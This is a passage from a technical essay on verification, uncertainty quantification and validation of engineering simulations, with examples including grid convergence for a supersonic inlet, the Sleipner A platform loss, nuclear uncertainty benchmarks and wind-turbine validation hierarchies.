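p = ln[(f₃ − f₂) / (f₂ − f₁)] / ln r

Solving the first two lines for F gives Richardson extrapolation:

F ≈ f₁ + (f₁ − f₂) / (rᵖ − 1)

NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, a tutorial on the NASA Glenn Research Center website, calculates pressure recovery for the air inlet of a supersonic aircraft. Pressure recovery is the fraction of the incoming air's total pressure that the inlet preserves. It is 0.97050 on the finest grid, 0.96854 at twice the spacing and 0.96178 at four times the spacing. The differences between successive grids are 0.00676 and 0.00196, and their ratio is 3.45, so the observed order is p = ln 3.45 / ln 2 = 1.786, compared with the scheme's formal order of 2. Extrapolation adds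 0.00196 / 2.45 = 0.0008 to the finest-grid value, giving 0.9713.

The extrapolated value is itself only an estimate, and the true solution is about as likely to lie beyond it as short of it. An error band that just reached it would therefore contain the true solution only about half the time. In *Perspective*, a 1994 paper, Patrick Roache proposed a wider band, the grid convergence index:

GCI = Fs · |(f₂ − f₁) / f₁| / (rᵖ − 1)

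Fs is a safety factor. Roache recommends 1.25 when three grids show that the observed order matches the formal one, and 3 when there are only two grids and the engineer has to assume the order p. Roy cites two studies in which 1.25 worked well, though in one of them, which used at least sixteen grids per problem, it did so only on the finer grids.

The inlet's index is 1.25 × 0.00202 / 2.45, or about 0.10 percent. The later comparison with experiments includes this numerical error as one term of the uncertainty.

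The division by rᵖ − 1 matters because many engineers report the difference between the solutions on two grids as the error, which can be misleading. Roy shows that a 5 percent difference means an error of about 0.7 percent if the scheme is third-order and the grid spacing doubles, but about 9 percent if the scheme is first-order and the spacing increases by a factor of 1.5.

The tutorial attaches the 0.10 percent band to the extrapolated value, 0.9713, but the index measures the error of the finest-grid value, 0.9705. A better statement of the result is therefore 0.9705 ± 0.0010.

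The tutorial also checks that the grids are fine enough by dividing the index for the two coarser grids by rᵖ times the index for the two finer ones. The result is 1.002, and the tutorial treats this as evidence that the grids are fine enough. But p is calculated from the same three values, so the ratio always reduces to f₁/f₂, which is close to 1 whenever the two finest grids give similar answers. The observed order is better evidence, because it is fairly near 2. A fourth grid would be a real test, because the engineer could predict the result before running the simulation.

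### When extrapolation fails

Richardson extrapolation requires a smooth solution and grids fine enough for the C·hᵖ term to dominate (the asymptotic range). Shock waves violate the smoothness requirement because pressure changes very abruptly across them, and a Taylor series can't describe a jump. Roy cites work suggesting that calculations of frictionless flow with shocks drop to first-order accuracy on fine grids, whatever the scheme's formal order.

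The NPARC tutorial says extrapolation is invalid near a shock but "it is still felt" to apply to quantities computed from the whole flow, such as pressure recovery. The tutorial gives no evidence for this opinion. Manufactured solutions don't help much here, because they also have to be smooth. It was still an open research question how to verify a code on shocks when Roy wrote.

Grids that are too coarse are a more common problem. Halving the spacing of a three-dimensional grid creates eight times as many cells and usually requires time steps half as long, so the run takes about 16 times as much computation. With three grids, each with half the spacing of the one before, the finest run takes about 256 times as much computation as the coarsest. Engineers without enough computing power for this may never reach the asymptotic range. Roy warns that the error estimate may then be essentially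 random, so that no safety factor is sure to be large enough.

Large-eddy simulation of turbulence adds a further difficulty. It computes the large eddies and uses a model for those too small for the grid. Usually, refining the grid also changes which eddies need the model. The three answers then come from slightly different sets of equations, so there is no single F for them to approach.

Models that average out all the eddies do have a fixed F, but their errors can still fail to shrink at the expected rate in parts of the flow. Roy describes a calculation of the heating of a sharp cone at eight times the speed of sound. The estimated error fell from as much as 8 percent on the coarsest grid to about 0.5 percent on the finest in the smooth part of the flow. The errors shrank at the expected rate everywhere except where the flow turned turbulent.

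In a chaotic flow, tiny differences grow until two runs have quite different eddies at any given moment, so refining the grid can't make them agree in detail. Averages over a long time may still converge, but an average over a finite run has random error, and the formula for the observed order p is very sensitive to that error. If the value on the finest grid in the inlet example were off by up to 0.001 in either direction, the observed order could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.8, and the extrapolated value from 0.970 to 0.974.

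Stopping the solver too early has a similar effect. Most programs solve their equations by repeatedly improving an approximate solution. For measuring the observed order, Roy advises continuing until the error left by stopping is less than a hundredth of the discretization error.

### The loss of Sleipner A

On 23 August 1991, engineers in a fjord near Stavanger, Norway, were lowering the concrete base of the Sleipner A gas platform into the water for a test. A wall cracked, and water rushed in faster than the pumps could remove it. The base sank in about 18 minutes. All 22 people on board escaped unhurt (Lindberg, *Sleipner A GBS*). Collins, Vecchio and colleagues put the total loss at about 700 million dollars (*Failure of an Offshore Platform*, 2000).

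The base was a cluster of 24 large cells with small triangular gaps between them, called tricells. Seawater filled the tricells and pressed on their walls. Each wall passed this load to its two ends as shear, the force that tends to slide one part of the wall past the next.

The designers computed the forces with a model of 23,000 finite elements. *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (Oil & Gas Journal, 1991) reported that the computed shear where the structure failed was 53 percent of the correct value, a shortfall of 47 percent. Later accounts put the shortfall at 43 to 45 percent.

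Wackers (2004), in *Resonating Cultures*, used interviews and internal reports to reconstruct how the mesh came about. To shorten the span of the tricell walls, the designers filled the corners with an extra triangular element, which left four elements along each wall instead of six. Some of the elements were also skewed. After outside reviewers raised concerns about irregular elements, the team reviewed them case by case and kept those in the tricells, whose angles were off by 13 and 26 degrees, well within the 45 degrees its handbook allowed.

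Wackers concludes that there was "no error", because the team broke no rule and every review approved the mesh. This explains well why nobody intervened, but Wackers accepts that the forces were wrong. The handbook gave a general rule about the shape of elements, which an engineer couldn't use to determine how large the error in this wall was. Repeating the calculation on a finer mesh could have indicated its size directly.

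Engineers could also have checked the shear by hand. NAFEMS, an association for engineering simulation, points out in *The Sleipner Incident* (2016) that, by symmetry, each end of the wall carries half the load. In its simplified geometry the wall is 5 metres long, so the shear per metre of height is 2.5 metres times the water pressure. At the depth of failure, about 65 metres, this is about 1.6 million newtons per metre.

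NAFEMS also found that the error depended on how an engineer calculated the shear from the finite-element results. The forces at the corners of the elements gave the exact shear even on the coarsest mesh. Adding up the stresses inside the elements gave the wrong sign on one side of the critical section when the mesh was coarse, and on the finest mesh the values on the two sides still differed by about 20 percent. A refinement study therefore has to use the same quantity as the design, calculated in the same way.

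But better numerical work might not have saved the platform. The wall had to withstand 105 metres of water, the planned 70 metres times a safety factor of 1.5. Collins and colleagues report that the concrete code's formula for shear strength predicted failure at 120 metres, so the wall might have passed even with the correct shear force. Statoil's investigators also concluded that correct forces alone would not have led to a correct design, because the joint needed its own detailed analysis.

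Verification can't show that a strength formula is wrong, because that requires tests on real concrete. Collins and colleagues used a model developed from such tests. Its first run on the structure predicted failure at 62 metres, close to the observed 65, though they already knew the observed figure. The engineers calculated the replacement's design by hand.

### What a machine-checked proof adds

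An order test gives evidence only about the options and inputs tested. In his 2002 article *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, which has the same title as Salari and Knupp's report, Roache claimed that the method has a "theorem-like quality" when combined with grid refinement. A theorem, however, would cover every input that meets its assumptions. Roy thought in 2004 that a formal proof of a simulation code's correctness was probably not forthcoming.

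Researchers have since proved some smaller programs correct with proof assistants, software that checks every step of a mathematical argument. An early proof, written in Rocq (then called Coq), covered a C program for the one-dimensional wave equation. It bounds both the discretization error and the rounding error, which comes from storing numbers with a limited number of digits. *A Rocq Formalization of Simplicial Lagrange Finite Elements* (2026) applies the same approach to the mathematics of finite elements on triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts.

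*Shock with Confidence* (2025) deals with equations whose solutions can contain shocks, where order tests are weakest. Its software generates C programs from a description of the equations and automatically proves certain properties of the programs, including stability, meaning that errors don't grow out of control as the calculation advances. The proofs are complete for three fairly simple systems, including Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism, but only partial or conditional for a simplified model of gas flow. Proving stability is worthwhile, but it does not establish how accurate the answer is on a particular grid.

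Work in Lean, a proof assistant that many mathematicians use, started later. In November 2025, *Verifying Numerical Methods with Isabelle/HOL* (2025) noted that Lean, as far as its authors knew, had no framework for verifying numerical algorithms. *FloatLib* (2026), a Lean library of verified computer arithmetic, had appeared by September 2026. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026), from November, lists a Lean library for computational mathematics and another general library that people write and review with the help of AI agents. If AI makes proofs easy to produce, more of the difficulty will lie in deciding what to prove.

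A proof that a program solves its equations correctly takes the equations as given, and formal proofs about AI systems likewise depend on their model of the world. A program proved correct for the clamped beam would still model the wing's support as perfectly rigid. A finite-element program proved correct could have returned the same low shear force on Sleipner's mesh, because the mesh was part of the input. A theorem could in principle bound the error for a given mesh, but Roy notes that such bounds contain a constant that is hard to determine and often too large to be useful. Even with a perfect bound, the designers would have used the shear force in a formula that overestimated the wall's strength by almost a factor of two.

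## Carrying input uncertainty through to the result

A verified program computes one result for one set of inputs, but engineers rarely know the inputs exactly. To find out how much the result could vary, they list the uncertain inputs and state whether each uncertainty comes from variation or ignorance. They then propagate the uncertainties, which means computing how they affect the result, and work out which inputs matter most.

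### A beam by hand

A cantilever with a load P at its tip deflects there by

δ = PL³ / (3EI)

where L is the length, E the stiffness of the material and I the contribution of the cross-section. Suppose the expected deflection is 10 millimetres, the engineer knows I exactly, and the standard deviations are 10 percent for the load, 1 percent for the length and 5 percent for the stiffness. The length enters as a cube, so its 1 percent counts three times. If the inputs vary independently, the relative uncertainty of the deflection is approximately

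√(10² + (3 × 1)² + 5²) = √134 ≈ 11.6 percent

or 1.16 millimetres. Independence matters here. If stiffer beams always carried heavier loads, the two effects would partly cancel and the total would be about 6 percent.

The three percentages are harder to get right than the arithmetic. NASA warns that small samples typically understate how much a quantity varies. For example, the range from the lowest to the highest of three measurements contains, on average, only half of the population. NASA also advises caution in calling an uncertainty aleatory, because doing so usually simplifies the calculation but can produce very misleading results.

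### Sampling the model

Most simulations have no formula to work with, so engineers use Monte Carlo sampling. The computer draws a random value for each input from its distribution, runs the model, records the result and starts again. If the three inputs of the beam follow normal distributions, about 5.0 percent of the simulated beams bend by more than 12 millimetres.

The error of the computed average is σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of the results and N is the number of runs. For the beam, 100 runs give the average deflection to within about 0.12 millimetres and 10,000 runs to within about 0.012, so each extra digit of accuracy takes a hundred times as many runs. The rarer an event is, the more runs it takes to estimate its probability. An estimate to within a tenth of the true value takes about 1900 runs for a probability of 5 percent and about 100 million for a probability of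 one in a million. The number of uncertain inputs does not appear in these formulas, so the method suits models with dozens of them.

Latin hypercube sampling spreads the runs more evenly than plain random sampling. For 100 runs, it divides each input's distribution into 100 slices of equal probability, takes one value from each slice and pairs the values of different inputs at random. This works best when each input's effect on the result is almost independent of the other inputs. The beam's inputs behave this way, so a large Latin hypercube sample would estimate the average with about a twentieth of the error of a plain random one.

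Nuclear safety analysts often need only an upper limit, and Wilks' formula gives them one from few runs. The chance that 59 independent runs all fall below the 95th percentile is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 percent, so the highest result is above that percentile with 95 percent confidence. *Main Results of the OECD Best Estimate Methods, Uncertainty and Sensitivity Evaluation* (Glaeser, D'Auria and colleagues, 2011) recommends 150 to 200 runs when the result is close to a regulatory limit. It also advises against Latin hypercube sampling for this purpose, because the formula requires simple random sampling.

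When one run takes a day, even 59 runs are a burden. Engineers can instead run the slow simulation a few dozen times, fit a fast approximation, called a surrogate model, to the inputs and outputs, and sample the surrogate. *A differentiable PCA-GPR surrogate framework for full-transient Bayesian inverse uncertainty quantification* (2026) does this for nuclear cooling systems, using Gaussian process regression to fit the surrogate.

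A surrogate adds its own error. The hand calculation, for example, replaces the beam formula with a simple surrogate that is a straight line in each input. If the load is 20 percent high, the length 2 percent high and the stiffness 10 percent low, the formula gives 14.1 millimetres and the surrogate gives 13.6. The surrogate puts 4.2 percent of beams above 12 millimetres, compared with 5.0 percent for the formula, and more samples would not correct this. Engineers therefore hold back some runs of the slow simulation to measure the surrogate's error. Those runs should include the extreme conditions that matter for safety, because a surrogate with a small average error can still be inaccurate there.

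### Which inputs dominate

Sobol indices divide the variance of a result among the inputs. The first-order index of an input Xᵢ is

Sᵢ = Var(E[δ | Xᵢ]) / Var(δ)

To compute the index for an input Xᵢ, the engineer fixes Xᵢ at one value, averages the result over all the other inputs, and repeats this for other values of Xᵢ to see how much the average changes. For the beam, the indices are roughly the squared terms divided by 134, or 75 percent for the load, 19 percent for the stiffness and 7 percent for the length. Knowing the load exactly would reduce the total uncertainty from 11.6 to 5.8 percent, while knowing the length exactly would reduce it only to 11.2 percent.

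The total index also includes the input's interactions with others. Writing X₋ᵢ for all the inputs except Xᵢ, it is

Tᵢ = 1 − Var(E[δ | X₋ᵢ]) / Var(δ)

Interactions account for only about 0.3 percent of the beam's variance, but in other models they can account for all of it. For example, if a result is the product of two independent inputs that each vary symmetrically around zero, both first-order indices are zero and both total indices are 1, so an engineer who looked only at first-order indices would discard both inputs.

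In large models, analysts have to rank the uncertain inputs before the main analysis. COSYMA, a program for estimating the consequences of nuclear accidents, has many hundreds of them. The European Commission judged that varying them all in a single analysis was unfeasible, so analysts studied the program part by part and kept only the inputs that contributed most to the uncertainty for a final analysis of the whole program.

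Any such ranking depends on the ranges the engineer assumed. If the engineer had put the load uncertainty at 3 percent, stiffness would have come first. An input given too narrow a range therefore looks unimportant, and nobody is likely to investigate it further.

### When stiffness is unknown

Suppose now that all the beams come from one batch of metal whose stiffness nobody has measured. The uncertainty about it is then epistemic, and the engineer knows only that it lies within 10 percent of the handbook value. (A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 percent has about 95 percent of its probability in that range.) Load and length still vary at random, so each possible stiffness gives a whole distribution of deflections:

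| Stiffness of the batch | Median deflection | Beams above 12 mm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% above handbook value | 9.1 mm | 0.1% |
| Handbook value | 10.0 mm | 3% |
| 10% below handbook value | 11.1 mm | 22% |

Together these distributions form a band called a probability box. For any deflection limit, the band gives the lowest and highest probabilities of exceeding it. For a limit of 12 millimetres, the probability is between 0.1 and 22 percent.

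Engineers usually compute the box with two nested loops. The outer loop steps through possible values of the unknown inputs, and for each one the inner loop runs a Monte Carlo sample of the inputs that vary. For the beam, the outer loop needs only the two ends of the stiffness range, because deflection always falls as stiffness rises. In other models the worst case may lie inside the range, and finding it can take many more runs.

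### One distribution or a band?

Many analysts would, with good reason, give the unknown stiffness a distribution anyway and report a 5 percent chance of failure. A manager can weigh that figure against the price of a thicker beam, but can do much less with a range from 0.1 to 22 percent. If an engineer thinks the handbook value is more likely than the extremes, an interval leaves that information out. Choosing the interval also takes judgement, since nobody can be sure the stiffness isn't 11 percent low.

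More than one in five beams in this batch could fail, although the customer might read the 5 percent figure as one in twenty. The figure is an average that includes stiffnesses the batch does not have, so the customer cannot use it to predict how many of these beams will fail.

Assigning probability distributions to unknown inputs can also understate the uncertainty in the result. If ten unknown inputs each shift a result by between −1 and +1 millimetre, the total shift could be as large as 10 millimetres. Modelling them as independent uniform distributions gives a 95 percent probability that the total is within about 3.6 millimetres of zero, even though nobody has shown that the ten errors are independent. The assumed shape of the distributions matters most when the tolerable probability is tiny, as in aviation, where the limit for a catastrophic event is one in a billion per flight hour.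 Few engineers have the data to justify the far tail of an input distribution.

Owhadi, Sullivan and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification*, propose computing the tightest bounds that follow from what the engineer knows. Their simplest example uses only an average. If beams deflect by 10 millimetres on average and never by less than zero, the probability that a beam deflects by at least 12 millimetres can be at most 10/12, or about 83 percent. The worst case is a population in which 83 percent of the beams deflect by exactly 12 millimetres and the rest do not deflect at all. Engineers would reject such a population because they know more about the beams than the average, and they should state what else they know, since each further justified assumption can tighten the bound.

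It seems best to compute the band first, because someone who sees only the 5 percent can't recover the band from it. Anyone who wants a single number can still assign weights to the possible stiffnesses afterwards.

### Ranges that are too narrow

Whichever description engineers choose, they need a source for the ranges. Nuclear analysts have mostly relied on expert opinion or their own estimates, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Inverse Uncertainty Quantification of Physical Model Parameters* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2021). Two international exercises tested the resulting uncertainty bands on a loss-of-coolant accident, in which a pipe breaks and the reactor core loses its cooling water.

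In BEMUSE, which ran from 2004 to 2010, ten teams first analysed a test in LOFT, an experimental facility with a nuclear core. Each team computed uncertainty bands for two peak temperatures of the fuel's metal cladding and for the times of two events. At most about four of the 40 bands should have missed the measured value, but six did, four of them for the time at which the emergency water tanks began to inject. This excess is modest, though the test was old and its results were already published. The disagreement about width is more worrying, because the widths of the bands for the first temperature peak ranged from 138 to 471 kelvin.

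The exercise then moved to a simulated accident at the Zion power plant in the United States. The organisers supplied a common list of uncertain inputs with ranges, but not every team used all of it. The 14 teams' bands for the peak cladding temperature overlapped only between 1221 and 1238 kelvin, so the true temperature would have to lie in that range for every band to be right. Glaeser and colleagues report that some participants in BEMUSE set ranges that were too narrow for important inputs, based on expert judgement rather than enough experience of validating the code. They still consider the methods mature enough for licensing reactors, and argue that people with different experience will arrive at different bands. That is a reasonable defence of the mathematics, but a regulator usually sees only one team's band and can't tell from it how much other teams' bands would differ.

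In PREMIUM, the follow-up, participants tried to replace judgement with data by inferring the input ranges from FEBA, a set of German experiments in which cold water floods back into a hot bundle of rods. They then predicted the results of PERICLES, a similar set of French experiments, without seeing them. According to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Post-BEMUSE Reflood Model Input Uncertainty Methods (PREMIUM) Benchmark* (2017), the standard bands should have covered about 94.5 percent of the measurements. They covered 83 percent for FEBA, whose data the teams had used, and 65 percent for PERICLES.

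Two teams estimated the uncertainty of the same friction model in the same program, and one put the friction multiplier between 0.73 and 0.77 while the other put it between 0.1 and 7.3. Narrow bands tended to miss the measurements, and the bands that covered them were often too wide to be informative.

Narrow input ranges explain only part of the shortfall. PERICLES also involved sideways flows that FEBA did not, and several teams' central predictions were poor. Expert judgement is not always the cause of narrow ranges. One team compared its own judgement with two methods of inferring ranges from data, and judgement gave the widest range for all three inputs.

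A later exercise, ATRIUM, suggests one reason inferred ranges are too narrow. In their 2025 presentation *How to quantify uncertainties in thermal-hydraulic simulations for nuclear safety?*, Ghione, Sargentini and Damblin report that only two-level methods passed ATRIUM's first check, which was to cover 95 percent of the measurements. These methods let a parameter vary from test to test and estimate how much it varies. If a method instead assumes one fixed value, its estimated range for that value narrows as data accumulate, even if the model errs differently in every test. The presenters' own team covered 272 of 275 measurements, but had first removed the tests with short nozzles, which were difficult to model with its program. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *ATRIUM Project spotlights best practices in nuclear thermal-hydraulics uncertainty quantification* describes a final exercise on a more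 complex Japanese experiment. The final report was still in preparation after the last meeting in November 2025.

A range that is too narrow makes a design look safer than it is, especially where engineers judge safety by dividing the margin by the uncertainty, as the US nuclear weapons laboratories do.

### Errors that no input represents

Even with perfect input ranges, the results would miss errors in the model's form, because every run solves the same equations. Suppose the real beam's support flexes slightly, so that the tip typically drops 2 millimetres further than it would if clamped. About half of the real beams would then deflect more than 12 millimetres, but a million runs of the clamped model would still put that share at 5.0 percent, with a sampling error of 0.02 percentage points.

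If an engineer widened the stiffness range until it covered the measured deflections of short beams, the range would be wrong for long ones, because the bending of a beam grows with the cube of its length, while the drop caused by a turning support grows with the square. Glaeser and colleagues likewise caution that an uncertainty analysis may not make up for deficiencies in the code. Engineers need measurements of the real system to estimate the model discrepancy, which is the difference that remains between reality and the model at its best parameter values.

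## Comparing a simulation with experiments

To look for errors in a model's form, engineers begin with simple experiments, in which fewer things can go wrong at once than in a test of the complete system. Testing a complete wind turbine, for example, involves a rotor about 100 metres across in wind that nobody controls. If the computed power disagrees with the measured power, the fault could lie in the simulated airflow over the blades, the simulated bending of the blades, the wind speed fed into the simulation or the instruments. Even if they agree, two of these errors may have cancelled each other.

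### From an airfoil to a turbine

Specialists call a set of such experiments, ordered from simple to complex, a validation hierarchy. Maniaci and Naughton (2019), in *V&V Integrated Program Planning for Wind Plant Performance*, drew one up for the US Department of Energy. It has four tiers and 18 kinds of experiment:

| Tier | What each experiment contains | Examples | Kinds of experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
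| Separate effects | One phenomenon | Airflow over a fixed airfoil; a vortex from a blade tip | 5 |
| Integrated effects | Two or more phenomena | A pitching airfoil; an airfoil with ice; a 0.2-metre turbine in a wind tunnel | 7 |
| Subsystem | A component, or the whole turbine at reduced size | A pitching blade; turbines with rotors of 1, 5 and 30 metres | 5 |
| System | A full-size turbine in the field | A rotor of about 100 metres | 1 |

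An airfoil is the cross-section of a blade, and it pitches when its angle to the wind changes.

The tiers help engineers locate an error. Suppose a model predicts the force on an airfoil correctly in a steady flow but not when the airfoil pitches. The error probably lies in how the model represents unsteady flow, because little else changed between the two tests. In a test of a full turbine, the same error would be hard to separate from dozens of others.

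*Verification, Validation, and Predictive Capability in Computational Engineering and Physics* (Oberkampf, Trucano and Hirsch, 2003) applies the same idea to a hypersonic cruise missile. It advises removing one kind of complexity at each lower tier, especially the coupling between physical processes. In the lower tiers, experimenters can build hardware solely for the comparison, because it does not have to work in a missile.

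### What gets worse towards the top

Full-size experiments are slow and expensive, so there are few of them. *Offshore Wind Energy Validation Experiment Hierarchy* (Maniaci, Naughton and colleagues, 2024) extended the planning of validation experiments to turbines at sea. Their experiment on a turbine with a fixed foundation would take five years to produce one year of measurements, with the other four spent on planning, developing and installing instruments, and analysing the data.

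The measurements also get poorer. In a wind tunnel, experimenters set the wind speed and can put sensors almost anywhere. At sea, there may be no mast to measure the incoming wind. Water can clog the sensors that measure the air's force on the blades, and there is no fixed ground for mounting the instruments that track how the blades bend. Maniaci and colleagues expect the largest experiments to give less detail and higher uncertainty than the targeted ones.

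Some phenomena do not occur in the lower tiers. Rotation, for example, substantially increases the forces on a blade, and tests on fixed blades cannot validate a model of that effect. A rotor 0.2 metres across does rotate, but it represents a large one poorly. At the same wind speed, its Reynolds number, which compares the air's momentum with its viscosity, is about 500 times lower than that of a 100-metre rotor, so the air may separate from the blade under quite different conditions.

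Interactions between parts can also make small errors grow. Suppose the wind's load twists a blade, and the twist adds to the load. If each unit of load adds another g units, the total is 1/(1 − g) times the original load. A model that overestimates g by 10 percent then predicts a total load about 11 percent too high when g is 0.5, but 67 percent too high when g is 0.8. A model could therefore do well in separate tests of the airflow and the blade's stiffness and still be too inaccurate to use for the two combined.

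Oberkampf and colleagues concede that the hierarchy rests on "linear-system thinking", the belief that confidence in the whole can be built from confidence in the parts. The hierarchy loses some of its value when strong nonlinear coupling links one tier to the next. This limitation is serious because strongly coupled systems are often the ones that engineers can't test whole. It is a reason to test more parts in combination rather than to abandon the hierarchy. Maniaci and Naughton put the largest share of their experiments in the second tier, where phenomena first occur together.

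The other difficulty is size. *Validation Hierarchy and Building a Credibility Case Using Validation Suites*, an abstract for an ASME symposium, says that the hierarchy works well as an organising principle, but that in practical engineering problems the details quickly become overwhelming.

### Ranking what the model has to get right

Engineers cannot run every experiment, so they usually choose among them with a phenomena identification and ranking table (PIRT), which nuclear engineers developed for reactor safety. Experts list the phenomena that affect the quantity of interest, then grade how important each one is and how well the model handles it. A phenomenon that is graded as important but poorly modelled needs more work, which may mean a new experiment.

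For the wind programme, more than 70 specialists contributed to the tables at meetings in 2014 and 2015. The tables grade the model separately on its physics, its code and how thoroughly anyone has validated it. A grade that matches the phenomenon's importance is green, a grade one level lower is yellow, and a grade two levels lower is red. These are three of the 22 rows for a single turbine:

| Phenomenon | Importance | Physics | Code | Validation |
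|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic stall | High | Low (red) | Low (red) | Low (red) |
| Distribution of load along the blade | High | Medium (yellow) | Low (red) | Low (red) |
| Instability from swirl in the wake | Low | Low (green) | Low (green) | Low (green) |

Dynamic stall can occur when a gust changes the blade's angle to the wind so fast that the lift overshoots and then collapses. It affects the loads that a turbine has to withstand. According to the table, the existing data come from airfoils not specific to wind turbines, or were measured at Reynolds numbers below those of a full-size blade. The second tier includes a pitching airfoil largely to fill this gap.

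The ranking leaves a planner with nine equal top priorities. It rates 16 of the 22 phenomena as highly important, and nine of those are red in all three columns. All 22 have the lowest grade for validation. The ratings vary so little partly because the organisers had already dropped some phenomena that were less important and well modelled. Maniaci and Naughton leave the final selection to a later document, which would take account of budgets, test facilities and the model's sensitivity to each phenomenon.

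Experts can also misjudge a phenomenon or overlook it, so Oberkampf and colleagues treat the table as provisional. If an experiment shows that a phenomenon the experts graded as important hardly matters, or reveals one that nobody had listed, the engineers have to revise the table and perhaps the whole plan. A sensitivity analysis helps check the experts' grades, but only for phenomena already in the model.

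### What makes an experiment a validation experiment

Oberkampf and colleagues regard the validation experiment, which is designed to determine how accurate a model is, as a new type of experiment. Most other experiments are meant to discover how a process works, build a model of it or find out whether a product is reliable. In a validation experiment, "the code is the customer", which changes what the experimenters measure. A manufacturer testing a prototype turbine cares mainly about its power and loads. A modeller also needs the stiffness of the blades, the condition of their surface and the wind across the whole rotor as inputs to the simulation.

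Modellers and experimenters should design the experiment together. The modellers run the simulation beforehand to find out which conditions matter and where sensors would be most informative. If the model omits a phenomenon, the simulation will not show that a sensor is needed where that phenomenon occurs, so some sensors should go where the experimenters' own experience suggests. Oberkampf and colleagues, however, describe the relationship between the two groups in fluid dynamics, at least in the United States, as competitive and frequently adversarial.

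The experimenters also have to measure the initial and boundary conditions. Otherwise the modeller has to guess them, and the guesses become adjustable parameters. For example, the power of a wind turbine running below its maximum output rises roughly with the cube of the wind speed, so a modeller who can choose a wind speed 3 percent higher or lower can hide an error of about 9 percent in the power.

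Modellers should make their prediction before they see the experimental results. Roy and Oberkampf (2012), in *Validation*, recommend that experimenters hand over all the inputs but none of the measured outputs. Modellers have many defensible choices to make, such as the mesh and the treatment of turbulence, and if they know the measured result, they are likely to stop adjusting these choices once the simulation matches it. Oberkampf and colleagues write that "predictive accuracy is gold, while posttest consistency is merely brass at best". Test conditions rarely match the plan exactly, so modellers usually have to rerun the simulation with the measured conditions. The rerun is still a blind prediction if they receive only the inputs. Contests between modelling teams often follow the same rule.

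The comparison must exclude data used for calibration, as it did in the tapered-beam example. Engineers who study vibrating structures often tune the stiffness of joints until the model fits a test. Oberkampf and colleagues report that most of these engineers call this validation, but it is calibration. The tuning is still useful because the physics of joints is poorly understood. The wind programme plans to calibrate the model with early results and compare it with later ones.

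Setting aside every tenth reading from a single run for later comparison gives little protection, because all the readings share the same sensor errors and weather. Setting aside whole experiments, preferably of another kind, is safer.

The measured result should not depend on the simulation. When researchers send a shock wave through a material, they often measure its density, pressure and velocity, then use a code to calculate its temperature. Comparing that temperature with the prediction of a similar code partly compares one code with another, rather than with an experiment.

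Finally, experimenters should measure details as well as totals, because a model that predicts too much force near the tip of a blade and too little near its root can still get the total thrust right. They should also estimate both the random and the systematic errors in their data. Repeating a measurement reveals random error, but a systematic error may appear only when someone repeats the experiment with different instruments or at another facility.

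### The difference and its uncertainty

Oberkampf and colleagues found that engineers often compared a simulation with an experiment by showing two colour plots side by side. They call this the "viewgraph norm" and argue that no serious quantitative conclusion can follow from it. A validation metric is a formula that measures the disagreement. The metric in ASME's V&V 20 starts from the comparison error, which is the simulation result S minus the experimental result D:

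E = S − D

Both results contain errors. S is off because of the model itself, the numerical solution and the inputs, and D is off because of the measurement. Writing δ for each error gives

E = δ_model + (δ_num + δ_input − δ_D)

The engineer knows E and wants δ_model. The errors in the brackets are unknown, but the engineer can estimate how large each is likely to be. The numerical uncertainty comes from a grid study, the input uncertainty from propagating the uncertain inputs, and the data uncertainty from the experimenters. If the errors are independent, their combined standard uncertainty is

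u_val = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²)

Suppose a simulation gives a rotor thrust of 105 kilonewtons and the measured thrust is 100. The numerical uncertainty is 1, the input uncertainty 3 and the data uncertainty 2. Then E = 5 and u_val = √(1 + 9 + 4) ≈ 3.7, so the model's error probably lies between 1.3 and 8.7 kilonewtons. In its worked example, ASME assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution and uses E ± 2u_val for 95 percent probability, which here gives an interval from −2.5 to 12.5 kilonewtons. The model might therefore overestimate the thrust by 12 percent or slightly underestimate it.

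E can be smaller than u_val simply because the measurements are uncertain, so this alone does not validate a model. The thrust model's E is larger than u_val, but a worse sensor could reverse that. If the data uncertainty were 10 instead of 2, u_val would be 10.5, and a difference of 5 would count as agreement. However, the 95 percent interval would stretch from −16 to 26, so the test would establish very little. *On the Interpretation and Scope of the V&V 20 Standard* (Eça, Dowding and Roache, 2020) explains that E is the centre of the interval and u_val determines its width, and that the procedure is not a pass/fail exercise. Oberkampf and colleagues likewise accept only weak conclusions when the uncertainties are large, and none when nobody has estimated the numerical error.

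Good data can have the opposite effect. If u_val were only 0.7 kilonewtons, the thrust model would fail the test badly, but the engineer would know that it overpredicted thrust by 3.6 to 6.4 kilonewtons under those conditions and could allow for the error.

The formula for u_val also requires the errors to be independent, which they often are not. In ASME's example of a finned-tube heat exchanger, the "measured" heat transfer is itself calculated from flow conditions. If the simulation uses the same flow readings as inputs, an error in a reading shifts both S and D and may partly cancel in E. The standard has separate procedures for such cases.

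Because the standard deals with one variable at a time, a turbine test with 100 sensors produces 100 values of E. Even with a perfect model, about five would differ from zero by more than 2u_val.

### Comparing whole distributions

When a product varies from one unit to the next, the engineer may need to know whether the model predicts the variation as well as the average. The area metric compares two cumulative distributions, which are curves showing what fraction of results lies at or below each value x:

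d = ∫ |F(x) − Sₙ(x)| dx

F comes from the simulation and Sₙ from n measurements. F is usually a smooth curve, while Sₙ is a step function that rises by 1/n at each measurement.

Suppose the model predicts that beams deflect by 9, 10, 10 or 11 millimetres with equal probability, and four tested beams deflect by 7, 9, 11 and 13 millimetres. Both sets average 10, so comparing averages would show no error. The area between the two curves is the average difference between the values when they are paired in order of size. Here the differences are 2, 1, 1 and 2, so the area is 1.5 millimetres. Roy and Oberkampf point out that the metric is easy to interpret because it has the same units as the quantity itself.

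The area metric needs many repeated measurements, because a staircase with few steps fits even the correct curve badly. The deflection of the beam with uncertain load, length and stiffness had a standard deviation of 1.16 millimetres. If the deflection is normally distributed, a perfect model would have an average area of about 0.7 millimetres with four measurements and about 0.15 with 100. Roy and Oberkampf illustrate the metric with four measurements, a realistic number for an expensive test. An engineer can judge how much of an area could be due to chance by drawing many samples of the same size from the model's predictions and computing the area for each.

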